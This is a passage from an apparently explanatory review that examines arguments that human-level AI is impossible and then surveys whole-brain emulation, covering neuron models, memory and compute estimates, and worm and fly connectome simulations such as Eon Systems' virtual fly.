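Here s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B<sub>s</sub> contains the ones a person might show in that situation. If there are 1,000 possible replies to a remark and a person might give 50 of them, a program that picks at random succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do a little better. The required margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of a situation's description grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

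The proof compares her task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A source produces strings of ones and zeros, each labeled one or zero. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the problem is to tell which. This problem is *NP-hard*, meaning a fast way to solve it would give a fast way to solve every problem whose solutions are easy to check. A method is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

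Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. She could feed it the labelled strings, treating each string as a situation and each label as a behaviour, and test the resulting program on new strings. She could repeat this several times and take the best result. If a perfect short program existed, her method would very probably have found a program that beat chance, and if none existed, no program it found could beat chance. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so it cannot exist if no NP-hard problem has a fast solution.

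The hardness of Perfect-vs-Chance comes from Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*. That proof uses randomness, so the argument must assume that even algorithms that use random numbers can't solve NP-hard problems quickly. This is slightly stronger than assuming P ≠ NP, which most experts believe but nobody has proved. The argument doesn't rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. An OpenAI system refuted that hypothesis in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow (October 2026) explained in "The Exponential Time Refutation", but this doesn't affect the theorem.

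The refutation makes it harder to say how hard Ingenia's task is. NP-hardness alone doesn't imply van Rooij and colleagues' claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an astronomical amount of resources. A running time of 2<sup>√n</sup> would count as intractable, but for n = 1,000 it is only about three billion steps, compared with about 10<sup>301</sup> for 2<sup>n</sup>.

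A more basic problem is that the proof uses no facts about people. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the comparison with Perfect-vs-Chance works only if Ingenia's method can learn from almost any source of data. But her task is to learn from human behaviour, which is highly structured. For example, human chess moves nearly always follow the rules. A method could exploit that structure and still fail on the artificial data in the proof.

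Guerzhoy shows how much this matters by replacing human behaviour in the proof with image classification. The proof would then show that no program can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, which neural networks learned to do in 2012, or to tell bright pictures from dark ones. The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short program could produce, but computer scientists have known something similar since the 1980s.

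Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that learning human behaviour is intractable, not that it is easy. To repair the proof, someone would have to define human-like behaviour precisely and show that data on such behaviour is hard to learn from. They could point out that people can carry out algorithms whose results are very hard to predict, such as those used in cryptography. But people usually do this with pen and paper, and a learner given the intermediate steps would have a much easier task.

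The length limit K is another weakness. Hirahara notes that in the hard cases, it is easy to find *some* rule that fits the data, but hard to tell whether a very short program could express such a rule. An engineer allowed to use a longer program would therefore avoid those cases. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia buy more memory, but they treat this as a new problem with a larger K and apply the theorem again. That is correct for arbitrary data, but it doesn't show that human behaviour becomes harder to learn each time the limit rises.

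They also apply the theorem to existing AI systems, which they call "decoys". They think these systems fail even Ingenia's low standard, and that people who find them human-like haven't tested them rigorously enough. But that standard only requires beating chance by a small margin, and language models predict the next word a person will write far better than chance. This is a good reason to doubt that the theorem describes what these systems do, though it doesn't refute the theorem itself, which is about how difficulty grows with size.

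Even if the proof were repaired, much of the case for human-level AI would still hold. The proof would rule out at most one way of programming digital computers, which is to have them learn from examples of behaviour. It wouldn't apply to an emulation, which would copy the brain that produces the behaviour. A system can also reach human-level performance without acting like a person, as a calculator does in arithmetic.

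### Systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, make the broader claim that no machine will ever have general intelligence. They think nobody can ever obtain the equations and starting conditions needed to calculate what a brain does, because people and their surroundings are complex systems that mathematics can describe only in part. They are materialists, so they don't appeal to a non-physical mind, and they don't deny that a computer could do the calculation if someone gave it those equations and conditions.

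Their main concept is *ergodicity*. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent per round, so an initial £100 becomes about £13,000 after 100 rounds. That average is high because a few players win enormous sums. A player who wins half the rounds has only about 52 pence left, since one win and one loss together multiply the money by 0.9.

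Machine learning normally assumes that a system will meet the same kinds of situation in use as in training. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this assumption, because it keeps producing new kinds of situation, so good results in training don't guarantee good results later. That is true, but a system can succeed without a guarantee. They predict that machines will be unable to cope with sequences of words or symbols that were absent from their training material. An AI system's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis counts against this prediction, because no training text could have contained it.

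Landgrebe and Smith also respond to the claim that a universal computer could simulate any finite physical system, a version of which the physicist David Deutsch proposed for quantum computers. They call the claim a conjecture and reply that applying it to a brain would require the initial quantum state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles and of the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. Nobody can measure all that. But they describe the difficulty as the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which is a weaker claim than that human-level AI is impossible in principle.

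Landgrebe and Smith add that even an exact simulation of one brain could not predict an open-ended world, but a person can't do this either. They define intelligence as the ability to respond well to new situations without preparation, and they say human brains have it. An exact simulation of a brain would have the same ability, so it would meet their definition without a general model of the world.

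If their argument succeeded, it would rule out any machine, digital or not, whose designers needed an adequate mathematical model of intelligence. It would not obviously rule out a device grown from living neurons, because growing one would not require such a model. How strongly the argument counts against emulation depends on how much of the brain a model has to include. Measuring 10<sup>26</sup> particles is hopeless, but a model built from cells and synapses would need far fewer measurements.

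## What would have to be copied to emulate a particular person's brain?

The number of measurements needed to model a brain's cells and synapses depends on which of their features matter, and neuroscientists don't agree on that. Copying a particular person's brain is even harder, because some measurements can be made only while the person is alive and others only after death.

### From a living brain to a running model

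Researchers start by recording the activity of neurons in the living brain while the person sees, moves and makes decisions. Ideally they also stimulate single neurons and watch how others respond, because many different circuits can produce the same spontaneous activity. Electrodes can detect individual spikes but reach few cells. Optical methods reach many more, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active neuron, but they are usually too slow to separate one spike from the next.

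Mapping the brain's structure destroys the brain, so it can only be done after death. Technicians fix the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron in two or merged two into one. The result is a *connectome*, a map of the neurons and the synapses that connect them.

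Modellers then write equations for the neurons and synapses and adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings. They hold back some recordings to test the result. Finally, they connect the model to a real or simulated body, which converts light and sound into sensory nerve signals and the model's motor signals into movement.

The main obstacle to copying a particular person's brain is recording its neural activity. Sampling every neuron in a human brain 200 times a second would produce about 17 trillion measurements per second, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect whole-brain recording in mammals to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. Mapping dead tissue has no comparable limit because the scan can take as long as necessary. They therefore suggest learning from small animals how a neuron's shape and molecules determine its behaviour, then using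 this to fill in the missing values for larger brains. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first human emulations to combine data from many brains, so they would not copy any particular person.

### Why a diary is not enough

Copying what a person has written, as with the language model trained on a diary, would be much easier than copying their brain. Someone who wrote 500 words a day for 60 years would leave about 11 million words, or some 66 megabytes of text. A list of the strengths of all the synapses in a human brain would be more than 30 million times as long.

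That comparison exaggerates the gap. Much of what a brain stores, such as how to speak English, is common to millions of people, and a language model can learn it from their writing. The diary only has to supply what is different about its author, though the childhood events it leaves out are still missing.

Zanichelli and colleagues expect such a model to fail in new situations. The failure might be hard to notice, because language models now handle many unfamiliar situations well. Given a new dilemma, the model would probably produce a sensible answer in the writer's style, but not necessarily the one the writer would have given.

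### Levels of detail

In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish eleven levels of detail for modeling a brain and estimate how much computing power most of them would need to run a human brain at normal speed.

| Level | What the model tracks | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Mental functions, or whole brain regions and their connections | no estimate |
| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
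| 4 | Individual spikes and the changing state of each synapse | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages in each part of a neuron | 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| 7–9 | Proteins, their states and their positions in the cell | 10<sup>26</sup>–10<sup>30</sup> |
| 10–11 | Single molecules, or quantum interactions between them | 10<sup>43</sup> or more |

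In an informal poll at the 2007 Oxford workshop, most participants thought that an emulation would need level 4, 5 or 6. Level 6 would take ten million times as much computing power as level 4.

A brain model can be detailed in one respect and crude in another, so Zanichelli and colleagues rate models separately on seven features: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, the ability of synapses to change, the detail of each neuron, the chemical signals that adjust neurons, and the precision of timing. The scale for wiring, for example, runs from random connections to a complete connectome with verified synapses. They count a model as covering a whole brain only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the brain's neurons.

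They use these features to define a "minimal brain emulation", the least a model must include to be a candidate emulation. A model that meets this minimum may still be inaccurate. Schons gives a shorter list of requirements: a wiring diagram, realistic neural activity, some non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, and wiring that changes with activity. No existing model has all of these.

### One neuron, step by step

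The *leaky integrate-and-fire* model, one of the simplest models of a spiking neuron, treats the cell as a leaky container of electric charge. Its voltage changes according to

τ du/dt = −(u − u<sub>rest</sub>) + RI.

Here u is the voltage across the cell's outer membrane, t is time, and u<sub>rest</sub> is the voltage at which the cell settles without input. I is the current flowing in from synapses and R is the membrane's resistance. The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage responds. When u reaches a threshold θ, the neuron produces a spike and u jumps back to a reset value.

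A computer works through this in small steps of length Δt:

u<sub>new</sub> = u + (Δt/τ) × [−(u − u<sub>rest</sub>) + RI].

Suppose a neuron rests and resets at −70 millivolts, has a threshold of −55 millivolts and a time constant τ of 10 milliseconds, and receives a steady current for which RI is 25 millivolts. With steps Δt of 2 milliseconds, Δt/τ is 0.2. In the first step the voltage rises by 0.2 × 25 = 5 millivolts, to −65. In the second the leak removes some of the gain, so the voltage rises by 0.2 × (−5 + 25) = 4, to −61. The next two steps take it to −57.8 and −55.2. The fifth takes it to −53.2, which is above the threshold, so the neuron spikes and returns to −70. It therefore spikes every 10 milliseconds, or 100 times per second. With half the current, the voltage would level off at −57.5 and the neuron would never spike.

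In a network, the current I comes from other neurons. Each incoming spike adds a pulse to I, and the strength of the synapse sets the size of the pulse.

If the neuron's firing threshold were −50 millivolts instead of −55, the same current would take eight steps to produce a spike, and the rate would fall to about 63 spikes per second. A map of which neurons connect to which would be the same in both cases.

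The model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of simulated time. The *Hodgkin–Huxley* model, which tracks the channels that let sodium and potassium through the membrane, needs from a few hundred to more than a thousand, but it reproduces the shape of real spikes. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments with separate voltages, since a dendrite can do some processing of its own. Two to five compartments may be enough for many purposes. Simulating every atom is infeasible at this scale, because such simulations usually cover less than a few millionths of a second, while an ion channel can take thousandths of a second to open.

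### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome doesn't directly give a synapse's strength, or even its sign, meaning whether it makes the next neuron more or less likely to spike. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from this roundworm, which is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. A neuron called AFD excites its neighbour AIY, even though AFD's genes suggest it should inhibit AIY through the transmitter glutamate. This happens because AFD also releases another chemical. Strength is easier to infer than sign. Zanichelli and colleagues describe work on mouse cortex in which the size of a synapse reliably predicted its strength.

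A wiring map also omits the number and type of ion channels in each cell, which determine its firing threshold and spike pattern. Many maps omit gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between neurons. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may matter too, though nobody knows how much of their activity an emulation would need to include.

*Neuromodulators*, such as dopamine and serotonin, are chemicals that change how neurons respond. They can switch a neuron from steady spiking to bursts, or silence a whole circuit, without changing any connections. Some of these signals don't use synapses. For example, *neuropeptides*, small protein-like molecules, can drift through the fluid between cells to any neuron with the right receptor. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* gives a draft map of this signaling in the worm, based partly on which neurons make each peptide and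 which have receptors for it. Researchers who also collect molecular data can therefore map some of what the wiring diagram omits.

The last omission is *plasticity*, the rules by which synapses change. In one common rule, a synapse gets stronger if the sending neuron spikes just before the receiving one, and weaker if it spikes just after. An emulation with fixed synapses might remember its childhood but couldn't form lasting memories of anything after it was switched on. It would do worse than an average human at any job that takes more than a few minutes to learn.

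Only some of these details have to come from the person being emulated. A given type of sodium channel works in much the same way in everyone, so researchers could measure it in other people's tissue. The strengths of the synapses that store memories differ from person to person, so researchers would have to measure those in the brain being emulated.

### How large a computer?

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. At about 7,000 synapses each, that makes

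86 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 7,000 ≈ 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses.

Storing the strength of each synapse as a four-byte number takes about 2.4 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes, or 2.4 petabytes. If the computer also has to store which neuron each synapse leads to, it needs another 37 bits per synapse, enough to pick out one neuron among 86 billion, and the total rises to about 5.2 petabytes. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, so it could barely hold all this. The microscope images would take about 2.4 zettabytes at a resolution of 10 nanometres, a million times as much as the synaptic strengths.

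Schons estimates that a human brain model with very simple neurons would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10<sup>19</sup> operations per second. Many simulations update every synapse 10,000 times a second. For 6 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, that makes 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second, which is roughly consistent with the estimated number of operations.

Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy gave lower figures, mostly between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second. He counted operations only when a spike arrives at a synapse, which he estimated happens 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> times a second across the brain, and allowed 1 to 100 operations each time. He thought 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second was more likely than not to be enough, and gave less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10<sup>21</sup> would be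 needed. But he was estimating the computing needed to perform tasks as well as a brain by any method. A faithful emulation might need far more, because it has to reproduce how the brain performs them.

Moving data is a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, has 288 gigabytes of memory and can read about 8 terabytes per second. About 8,300 of these chips could hold 2.4 petabytes of synaptic strengths, but each chip would take 36 milliseconds to read its memory once. A simulation that updates every synapse every tenth of a millisecond needs 10,000 of these reads for each second of brain activity. It would still be an emulation, but it would take at least 360 seconds to simulate one second, and the processors would be idle for most of that time.

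An *event-driven* simulation avoids most of this reading by updating a synapse only when a spike arrives. If neurons fire about once a second on average, only one in 10,000 fires during each step, and the chips can easily read the synapses involved. But each spike has to reach synapses that may be on thousands of different chips, so the links between chips limit the speed. A 2024 Fudan University simulation of 86 billion neurons, with only 600 synapses per neuron, ran on 14,000 chips at 1/120 of normal speed, mainly because these links were slow.

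Faster processors alone won't solve this. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and the bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. At those rates, processing speed grows roughly 240-fold in a decade, memory bandwidth 10-fold and the bandwidth between chips 5-fold.

### Does structure fix function?

The worm is a good test of whether wiring determines what a nervous system does, because researchers have had its connectome since 1986. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, the doctoral student Davy Deng argues that because researchers still can't emulate the worm, a wiring diagram must not contain enough information. The failure alone doesn't prove this, since modellers might not have found the right method. Randi and colleagues provide more direct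 evidence for Deng's claim.

Researchers used light to activate neurons one at a time in the heads of 113 worms, and recorded how the other neurons responded. This covered 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other. The researchers then built a model from the connectome, with standard assumptions about how neurons behave, to predict the responses.

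The model predicted larger responses in the pairs of neurons that had them, but overall it fit the data worse than predicting the average response for every pair would have. Adjusting the strengths and signs of the connections improved the fit, but it was still poor. The predictions were somewhat better for mutant worms that lack one of the main mechanisms for signalling outside synapses. For example, activating a neuron called RID set off strong responses in three types of neuron to which it has almost no wired path, and those responses shrank or disappeared in the mutants. The worms were immobilised, and even the non-mutant strain was less active than ordinary worms, so the exact numbers may differ in nature.

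*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans* (Creamer, Leifer and Pillow, 2024) reports much better results with the same kind of data. Its model allowed connections only where the worm has synapses, but learned the strengths of those connections from recordings in which researchers had stimulated neurons. In worms not used for training, the model predicted responses 92 per cent as well as the responses' own reproducibility allowed. Models with shuffled wiring did much worse, so the real wiring carries a great deal of information. But the wiring alone was not enough, because the connection strengths came from recordings of living worms.

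Adding connections outside the connectome didn't improve the predictions, which seems to conflict with the evidence for wireless signals. The fitted connection strengths may have compensated for the missing signals. If RID influences another neuron through a peptide, fitting a model without peptides can strengthen a chain of synapses between the two neurons until the chain produces the same response. Such a model could predict the response well but be wrong about its cause, which would make it a simulation of the response and not an emulation. Its predictions might then fail if a drug blocked the peptide.

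Models of the fly have the same problem. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, trained 50 models of the fly's visual system on a visual task. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, points out that two groups of these models did the task almost equally well, although one type of motion-detecting cell preferred opposite directions in the two groups. Recording from that type of cell could show which group was right, but testing performance could not. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes theoretical work in which recordings from a small subset of neurons were enough to choose between the many kinds of activity that one wiring diagram allows. If that holds for human brains, researchers might not have to record every neuron.

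Liu also tested how far conclusions about wiring depend on numbers that nobody has measured. In a model of the mushroom body, a centre for learning about smells in the fly's brain, the version with the real wiring remembered smells better than a shuffled version by nine percentage points when each used its best settings. When Liu allowed only settings consistent with measurements from real flies, the version with the real wiring did worse by the same margin. The result depended on what share of the active cells belonged to one subtype. At the share that imaging suggests, about 44 per cent, the model with the real wiring failed to learn at all. Real flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. In the circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, by contrast, the real wiring was necessary whatever the settings. Wiring seems to determine some functions almost completely, but not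 others.

### Could anyone read memories from a preserved brain?

Good preservation keeps a brain's proteins and other molecules in place as well as its wiring. The brain's electrical activity stops, but long-term memories may survive without it. People have kept theirs through operations in which surgeons cooled the body and stopped the circulation until this activity ceased.

In *What are memories made of?*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024 about whether a brain's structure is enough to store its memories. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 had presented work at a computational neuroscience conference. About 70 per cent agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, not of molecular details. Only 46 per cent agreed that a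 specific memory could in principle be read from a complete snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, while 32 per cent disagreed.

They also asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions by *aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation*, which fixes the tissue chemically before cooling it for storage. The median estimate was a 41 per cent chance that such a brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories. The median chance that an emulation would reproduce an animal's long-term memory behaviour was 40 per cent if researchers had recordings only from other members of its species, and 62 per cent if they had also recorded from that animal before preserving its brain. Respondents evidently thought that recordings of a living brain's activity contain useful information that its preserved structure might not.

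The answers clustered around 10 per cent and around 75 per cent, so the 41 per cent median does not represent a typical opinion. The memory specialists' median was 30 per cent, against 50 per cent for the others, but there were so few specialists that the difference could be due to chance. Only 12 per cent of the specialists and 7 per cent of the others whom the survey reached took part, and people interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The median dates by which respondents gave even odds of an emulation were 2045 for the worm, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human.

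### Mandelbaum's dilemma

In *Everything and More*, Mandelbaum begins his case against optimism about brain emulation by arguing that psychological states depend on more than the connectome, the map of the brain's wiring. He argues that emulation attracts people because it seems to offer a way to copy the mind without understanding it, which is most believable if only the connectome needs copying. But drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy within minutes, almost certainly without rewiring the brain, and hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour.

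This leaves the optimist with two options. One is to say that what matters is still how the parts work, but that the relevant parts are smaller than neurons. That leads back to his worry about having to copy a brain molecule for molecule. The other is to accept that consciousness depends on the brain's particular biology, so an emulation would not be conscious.

Mandelbaum argues that the second option also casts doubt on whether emulations would be intelligent. Wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way, so a system without feelings might have no desires. Many philosophers also think that a belief is partly a state that combines with desires to produce action, so a system without desires might have no beliefs either. Emulations would then be "giant calculators" with no reason to do anything, and nobody would know how to motivate them.

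His evidence about drugs and hormones is good, but it counts against copying the connectome alone, which the main advocates of emulation don't propose. Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 already includes the effects of neuromodulators, and Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on how well they represent neuromodulation.

A model can include chemistry without tracking every molecule. In the leaky integrate-and-fire model, a chemical that lowered the threshold from −50 to −55 millivolts would raise the firing rate from 63 to 100 spikes per second, and simulating this would only require changing one number. Giving every neuron a hundred extra numbers would add about 34 terabytes, or 1.4 per cent, to the 2.4 petabytes of synaptic strengths. Extra detail about synapses takes much more storage, because there are 7,000 times as many synapses as neurons. Ten extra numbers for each synapse would raise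 the total to about 26 petabytes, still far less than a molecule-by-molecule copy would need.

Mandelbaum's argument about motivation has a different weakness. When a hungry person walks to the fridge, a chain of physical events leads from the empty stomach to the leg muscles. An emulation that reproduced the brain's part in that chain would send the same signals to its legs, whether or not it felt hungry. Mandelbaum could reply that the chain runs through chemistry that the emulation lacks, but then the copy is incomplete and the chemistry should be added. He could also say that a state without feeling shouldn't be called "desire", but the emulation would still go to the fridge. To show that it would do nothing, he would have to show that feelings affect behaviour in a way that no model of the brain's physical workings could capture, and he sets that possibility aside by assuming that mental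 events are physical.

His argument is stronger on how much researchers would have to learn first. Even if they could copy a brain without understanding it, they would have to know which details to copy, and they don't yet know this for the worm. Storing a few more numbers per neuron takes little memory, but researchers would have to find those numbers for 86 billion neurons, in a brain that may never have been recorded while it was alive.

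## How far has brain emulation got?

Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain. Researchers have complete wiring maps of the worm and the fly, partial recordings of their neural activity, and models that reproduce a few of their behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues scored existing brain models from 0 to 3 on ten features and found that none did well on all ten.

### The worm

Sceptics often point out that nobody has yet emulated the roundworm *C. elegans*, forty years after researchers mapped its 302 neurons. But the map is less definitive than that suggests. Over 15 years, the team traced neurons by hand on printed microscope images and combined tissue from five worms, including a larva and a male. Later maps of single worms show that 40 to 50 per cent of synaptic connections can differ between two worms of the same age and sex.

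The bigger problem is a shortage of data on what the neurons do. In one of the largest studies that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, researchers filmed about 60 freely moving worms for 16 minutes each. They sampled some 150 neurons in the head, half of the worm's total, 1.7 times per second. Movement makes the neurons hard to track. Schons notes that a crawling worm's head swings nearly twice its own width every second, and that its body twists into shapes that no tracking software can follow. To measure a neuron's electrical properties directly, researchers have to immobilise the worm and cut it open, and they can measure only one or a few cells at a time.

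Modellers have had to guess the rest. OpenWorm, a community project launched in 2011, borrowed many of its ion-channel values from other species. Its virtual worm can crawl, but signals run only from the brain to the body. In BAAIWorm, published in 2024, signals also run from the body back to the brain. Its virtual worm has 136 detailed neurons and 96 muscles, and it zigzags towards a chemical attractant as real worms do. Its builders checked their neuron models against recordings from five neurons, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled a real worm's. No worm model yet includes neuropeptides, although the experiments by Randi and colleagues suggest that these carry some of the worm's fast signals.

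A different approach is to learn from recordings of neural activity alone, without modelling the biology. In 2024 Simeon and colleagues trained neural networks on data from 284 worms to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held up for 20 to 30 steps of 0.7 seconds each, or up to about 20 seconds. Judging by how quickly the errors shrank as the data grew, predicting two minutes would take data from roughly 8,400 worms. Even then the result would be a simulation rather than an emulation, since nothing in it has to correspond to the worm's synapses.

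The lack of a worm emulation is therefore weak evidence that emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet tried to build one with the necessary measurements.

### The fly

Models of the fruit fly have been more successful than models of the worm, even though the fly has almost 500 times as many neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of a female fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. Software traced the neurons, and people spent some 33 person-years correcting its work.

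In the same year, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in about the simplest way possible. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit with the same threshold, resting voltage and time constant. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses, positive for excitation and negative for inhibition, multiplied by a single constant that the modellers found by trial and error. So 20 synapses have four times the effect of five, whatever kind of neuron they belong to.

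When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to neurons that help move the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. Silencing those neurons in living flies blocked the movement, according to *Connectomics 2.0*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter. This is a striking success for such a crude model, but it probably owes something to the choice of animal. Mineault points out that fly brains are very similar to one another and that wiring drives much of what they do, whereas a lot depends on learning in the mammalian cortex.

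The visual model by Lappalainen and colleagues fits more of its parameters to a task. It covers 64 cell types, with about 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections, but cells of the same type share parameters, so it has only 734: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synaptic strengths. Training on film clips set all of them, without recordings from real neurons. Across the 50 trained versions, activity in the motion-detecting pathway still agreed almost entirely with the results of 26 studies of living flies.

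Dhawan (2026), in *FlyHack*, tested the same 50 versions on tasks they had not already been shown to do well. Flies turn when they look at a stationary pattern that brightens gradually across it, darkens abruptly and then repeats, apparently because they see it as moving. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 versions would respond as flies do. Three did so for the pattern and three for its mirror image, but none did for both. Many versions reproduced another illusion, in which a moving pattern seems to reverse direction when its light and dark parts keep swapping, but so did ordinary image-processing networks with no fly wiring. Silencing the main motion-detecting cells nearly abolished the response to movement in 40 versions but not in the other ten, so the versions lead to different conclusions about how much the fly's motion vision depends on those cells.

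*A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, published in September 2026, with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. The map is the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord, so researchers can trace a signal from the eye to the neurons that move a leg.

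A similar map of a female fruit fly contains nearly every neuron but is missing many of the connections between them. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, reports that the map has about 156,000 neurons and that 155 people spent 38.6 person-years correcting it. Even so, only 18 per cent of the detected synapses have an identified cell on both sides. The rest connect to at least one fragment that nobody has yet assigned to a neuron.

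The male map also led many people to post online videos of fly brains playing computer games. Mineault examined how people made these videos and found that most don't demonstrate a full loop from sensing to movement. For example, the fly that plays the rhythm game Beat Saber had memorized one track and made little use of visual input.

### Eon Systems' virtual fly

The best-known demonstration came from Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco. In March 2026 it announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain and released a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the company joined Shiu's brain model and Lappalainen's visual model to an existing virtual body with 87 joints. The system then repeats four steps:

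1. An event in the virtual world, such as sugar touching a leg, activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model calculates how its neurons respond over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. Software reads a few of the model's output neurons and turns their activity into simple commands, such as to turn or speed up.
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses.

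The third step leaves out most of what a real fly does. More than 1,000 *descending neurons* carry signals from a fly's brain to its nerve cord, and Eon reads only a handful. Two of them control steering and another controls forward speed. Their commands go to walking controllers, which are separate programs trained to move the legs by imitating real flies. Eon compares this to predicting where a car will go from its steering wheel, accelerator and brake, without modelling the engine. The comparison is reasonable, but under this design the connectome influences only where the simulated fly goes, not how it coordinates its six legs.

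Eon acknowledges that its staff chose by hand how strongly each output neuron affects the body. The model uses simplified neurons and largely lacks learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger, so the fly responds to sugar in the same way however much it has eaten. What the fly sees has little effect on what it does, and Eon calls this visual activity "somewhat 'decorative'". A 15-millisecond step may also be too slow for some behaviours. Eon adds that the work does not prove that structure alone is enough to recover everything a fly does.

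"Uploaded" was therefore the wrong word. Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, admits in The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* that the model is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests "digital twin" or "embodied model" instead.

### The digital sphinx

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Brunton's team at the University of Washington replied with *The digital sphinx*, a model that put a worm's brain in a fly's body. Signals from the fly's joints went to the worm's sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs. The team trained the network by reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for getting closer to a goal, in this case moving like a real fly.

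The sphinx walks very realistically. Worms have no legs, so the worm's connectome can't contain instructions for walking on six. The trained network must have learned how to do that, with the connectome supplying little more than varied activity to work from.

This shows that realistic walking is almost no evidence that a brain model is accurate. It is less damaging to the rest of Eon's demonstration because, by Eon's account, nobody trained a network to make its brain model produce the right commands. The commands come from particular neurons that experiments have linked to turning, walking or feeding in living flies. The feeding response comes from Shiu's model and has its own experimental support. But Eon had not published enough detail for outsiders to check the whole system. Srinivas Turaga, one of the scientists behind the visual model, told The Transmitter that it was unclear whether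 Eon's fly was any more accurate than a random network.

The journal *eLife* published three reviews alongside the sphinx paper. The reviewers welcomed the warning but wanted better evidence for it. Brunton's team had said a randomly connected network would do as well as the worm's connectome, but one reviewer pointed out that they hadn't tested this. Another noted that worms' wriggling and walking are both rhythmic, so the trained network might have exploited a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The third asked how anyone could have told that the model was meaningless without already knowing that it contained a worm's connectome.

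Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, ran the missing comparison with a fly connectome. They trained the connectome to control a virtual fly and gave three other networks the same training: a shuffled connectome in which every neuron kept its number of connections, a randomly wired network, and a standard artificial network. The table gives the average error in the fly's direction, in degrees.

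| Controller | Walking straight at 2 cm/s | Turning sharply at 3 cm/s |
|---|---|---|
| Real connectome | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Shuffled connectome | 7.8 | 13.6 |
| Random network | 12.1 | 125.4 |
| Standard network | 6.8 | 13.9 |

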